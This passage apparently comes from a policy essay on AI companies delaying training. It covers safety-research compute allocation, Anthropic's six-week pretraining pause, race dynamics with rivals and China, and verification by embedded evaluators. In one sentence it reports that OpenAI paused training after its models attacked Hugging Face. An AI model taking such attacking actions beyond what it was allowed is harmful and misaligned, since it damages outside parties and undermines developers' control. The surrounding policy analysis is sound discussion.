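Safety researchers need computing power as well as time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that can take extra computing power for safety work either from its customers or from its capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research also delays dangerous capabilities, which gives safety researchers longer to learn.

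In Gan's main scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting risk. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed research reduced the risk by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how fast safety research progresses, which nobody can measure well. But they suggest that a company that delays without giving its safety team more computing power may be wasting much of the delay.

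### Later training is not a pause in releases

In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the long first phase of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said no security incident had caused it.

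The delay concerns a model that does not exist yet, so Anthropic can still release models it has already trained, and its researchers can still work on new methods. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports the training delay correctly but also lists "pausing model launches" among the company's voluntary measures. Pausing a launch would be a separate decision, because it keeps a finished model from customers. The 14-day wait is also separate, because it affects how Anthropic uses a finished model internally.

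Lifland estimates that the later pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the true figure is probably slightly higher. Research continues in the meantime, so when pretraining starts, it can use better methods than it would have in November.

The timing of this delay matters more than its length. If a thief could copy the new model in its first month because Anthropic had not finished securing its computers, six weeks of security work beforehand would be worth far more than a six-week wait after the theft. OpenAI had also stopped training for two weeks earlier in the year, but only after its models had attacked Hugging Face, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026).

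Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining another model and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by checking what Anthropic's computers were running in November.

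### When rivals don't wait

Anthropic has delayed a release on its own before. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Claude came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so it might have been first without the delay. Anthropic learned more about its model, but OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in the meantime.

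Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not others follow. He compares Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, disagrees. He argues that if things had a hypothetical 80 percent chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and 60 percent with someone else, Anthropic would make the world less safe by dropping out.

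That argument depends on the accuracy of the two estimates, and each company has an obvious reason to think it is the 80 percent one. If OpenAI's staff make the same calculation about their own company, neither company stops, even if both would prefer that everyone stopped.

A law would remove that problem within the United States, which is why Amodei wants the longer wait to apply to every frontier company. Each company would then lose less by waiting. Investors didn't seem alarmed by Anthropic acting alone. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading after the November essay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

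Chinese companies would not have to obey an American law. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a 126-day delay would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead, and a delay of a year or two would use up all of it.

Amodei proposes protecting the lead with export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, but doubts that careful management and moderate caution will make superintelligence safe.

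Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so it would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed. A related post from the AI Futures Project, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), favours combining waiting periods with a limit on the share of computing power that companies may spend on capability research. The limit would slow research immediately, while a waiting period would have more effect as AI takes over more of the work.

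An agreement with China would also need a way to check that both sides were keeping to it. Inside one company, embedded evaluators can read the records and talk to staff. Amodei concedes that verifying compliance by an authoritarian government would be a serious challenge.
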